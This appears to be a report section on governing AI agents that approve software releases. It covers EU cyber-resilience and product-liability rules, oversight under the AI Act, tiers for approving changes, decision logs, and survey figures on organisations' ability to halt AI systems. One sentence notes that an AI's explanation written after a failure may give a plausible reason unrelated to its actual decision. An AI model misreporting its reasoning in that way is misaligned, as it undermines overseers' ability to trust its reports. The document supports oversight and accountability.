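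The EU Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software products, including apps. Manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, or of a severe incident that affects the product's security, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). A full notification is due within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident. A company that lets an AI release updates overnight needs somebody who can quickly identify which update caused the problem. From December 2027, manufacturers must also issue a declaration that the product meets the Act's requirements, signed by a named person on the company's behalf.

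**Compensation.** The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026; *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that Germany's new product liability law, which covers apps and AI systems, takes effect on 9 December 2026.

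Suppose the shop sells a heating controller under its own brand, and an AI-approved update makes the heater overheat and burn a customer's kitchen. The shop counts as the manufacturer because it puts its name on the product. The customer has to prove that the controller was defective, that damage occurred and that the defect caused it, but not that anybody was careless. Showing that the AI is usually better than a human reviewer therefore doesn't help the shop. The shop also can't argue that the controller was sound when it left the warehouse, because a manufacturer is also liable for defects in updates under its control. A clause in the terms of sale can't remove the customer's right to compensation.

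The directive also gives manufacturers a reason to keep good records. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer has shown that a defect is likely. A company that can't reconstruct how an AI approved a release may find it harder to defend itself.

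The AI supplier's liability is less certain. The directive covers makers of defective components, but an agent that writes or approves code doesn't usually become part of the finished product. The shop could still have a claim against the supplier under their contract.

The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. It does not cover purely financial losses, so the 3,000 overcharged customers would have to rely on contract or consumer law. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) makes this point about JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent.

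The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called in October 2026 for its return, while a centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. According to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, software in the US has largely escaped the liability rules that apply to other industries, though this has been changing.

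**Human oversight.** Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, which includes being able to understand a system's limits, resist automation bias, override its output and stop it. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed the deadline to December 2027 for eight listed categories of high-risk use, without changing the duty. AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2028.

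An AI that approves changes to an online shop isn't in any of the eight categories, which include policing, education and access to essential services. Two categories could apply to other release gates. One covers safety components of critical infrastructure, which might include an AI that approves updates to a power grid's controls. The other covers employment. A release gate could become a system that monitors workers if a company used the AI's verdicts to rate the developers who submitted the changes.

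Even then, Article 14 wouldn't require a person to approve each release. It requires case-by-case confirmation only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, where at least two people must check each match. A high-risk release gate could approve changes by itself as long as competent people could follow what it was doing and stop it.

### Arrangements a company can use

In GitLab's survey, 80% agreed that their organisation had adopted AI tools faster than policies to govern them. In the Black Duck survey, 30% said their use of AI coding tools was fully governed, and a quarter had no defined policy. Of the fully governed teams, 90% reported a major gain in efficiency, compared with 44% of the others. Black Duck presents this as a benefit of governance, but well-run teams may be better at both governance and efficiency, and people who call their team fully governed may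 also be inclined to rate its efficiency generously.

A company can start by sorting changes according to the damage they could do. AWS's agent leaves every approval to a person, which is simple but spends as much human attention on a spelling correction as on a payment. The shop might use these tiers instead:

| Type of change | Likely damage from an error | Who approves |
|---|---|---|
| Product descriptions | Wrong text until somebody corrects it | AI alone |
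| Page layout | Lost sales until the shop restores the old version | AI, with release to a few customers first |
| Discounts and prices | Wrong charges and refunds | AI and a person who knows the pricing rules |
| Payments, customer data and the release rules themselves | Losses the shop may be unable to reverse | Two people, with advice from an AI |

The tiers only work if each change is put in the right one. An allergy warning is part of a product description, but an error in it could kill somebody, so the shop would have to move such text to the last tier. The AI that wrote a change should not decide which tier it belongs to.

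An independent reviewer, whether a person or another model, should work from the written pricing rules instead of the author's account. This takes time, so it makes little sense in the first tier.

A decision log makes failures possible to explain, though it doesn't prevent them. For each release, the shop should record the exact version of the code, the version of the AI and its instructions, the test results, the verdict, and who set the rule that allowed the AI to decide. It also has to record when a person overrules the AI. Agents need their own accounts, or the log will have the same gap as the approval records at Bashi AI. An explanation that the AI writes after a failure can't replace the log, because the AI may give a plausible reason that played no part in its decision.

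During the overnight overcharging, the engineer on duty would need to roll back the faulty release and also stop the AI from approving new changes, because neither action accomplishes the other. The engineer would need permission to do both without waking a manager.

Many organisations seem unprepared to stop an AI system when something goes wrong. In ISACA's poll, 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt one after a security incident, 32% thought they could halt it within an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer. In the full results, ISACA (2026) reported that only 12% had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding AI. Another 39% didn't know whether such a process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*.

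These answers may make organisations look less prepared than they are, because an engineer may know how to stop a system when the company's auditor does not. The questions also covered all AI systems, not just those that release software. In Europe, 59% didn't know how long a halt would take and 21% said half an hour or less. These answers don't establish ISACA's suggestion that a faulty system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations, because some of those who didn't know may work at organisations that could stop one sooner.

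A company that halts its AI also needs a way to keep releasing software without it. If the AI normally approves 200 changes a day and engineers can properly review only 20, the other 180 will have to wait. The engineers should agree in advance which changes go first, starting with security fixes and repairs to whatever went wrong. They could rehearse on a quiet afternoon by switching the AI off, timing how long it takes to stop, and releasing one small change by hand.
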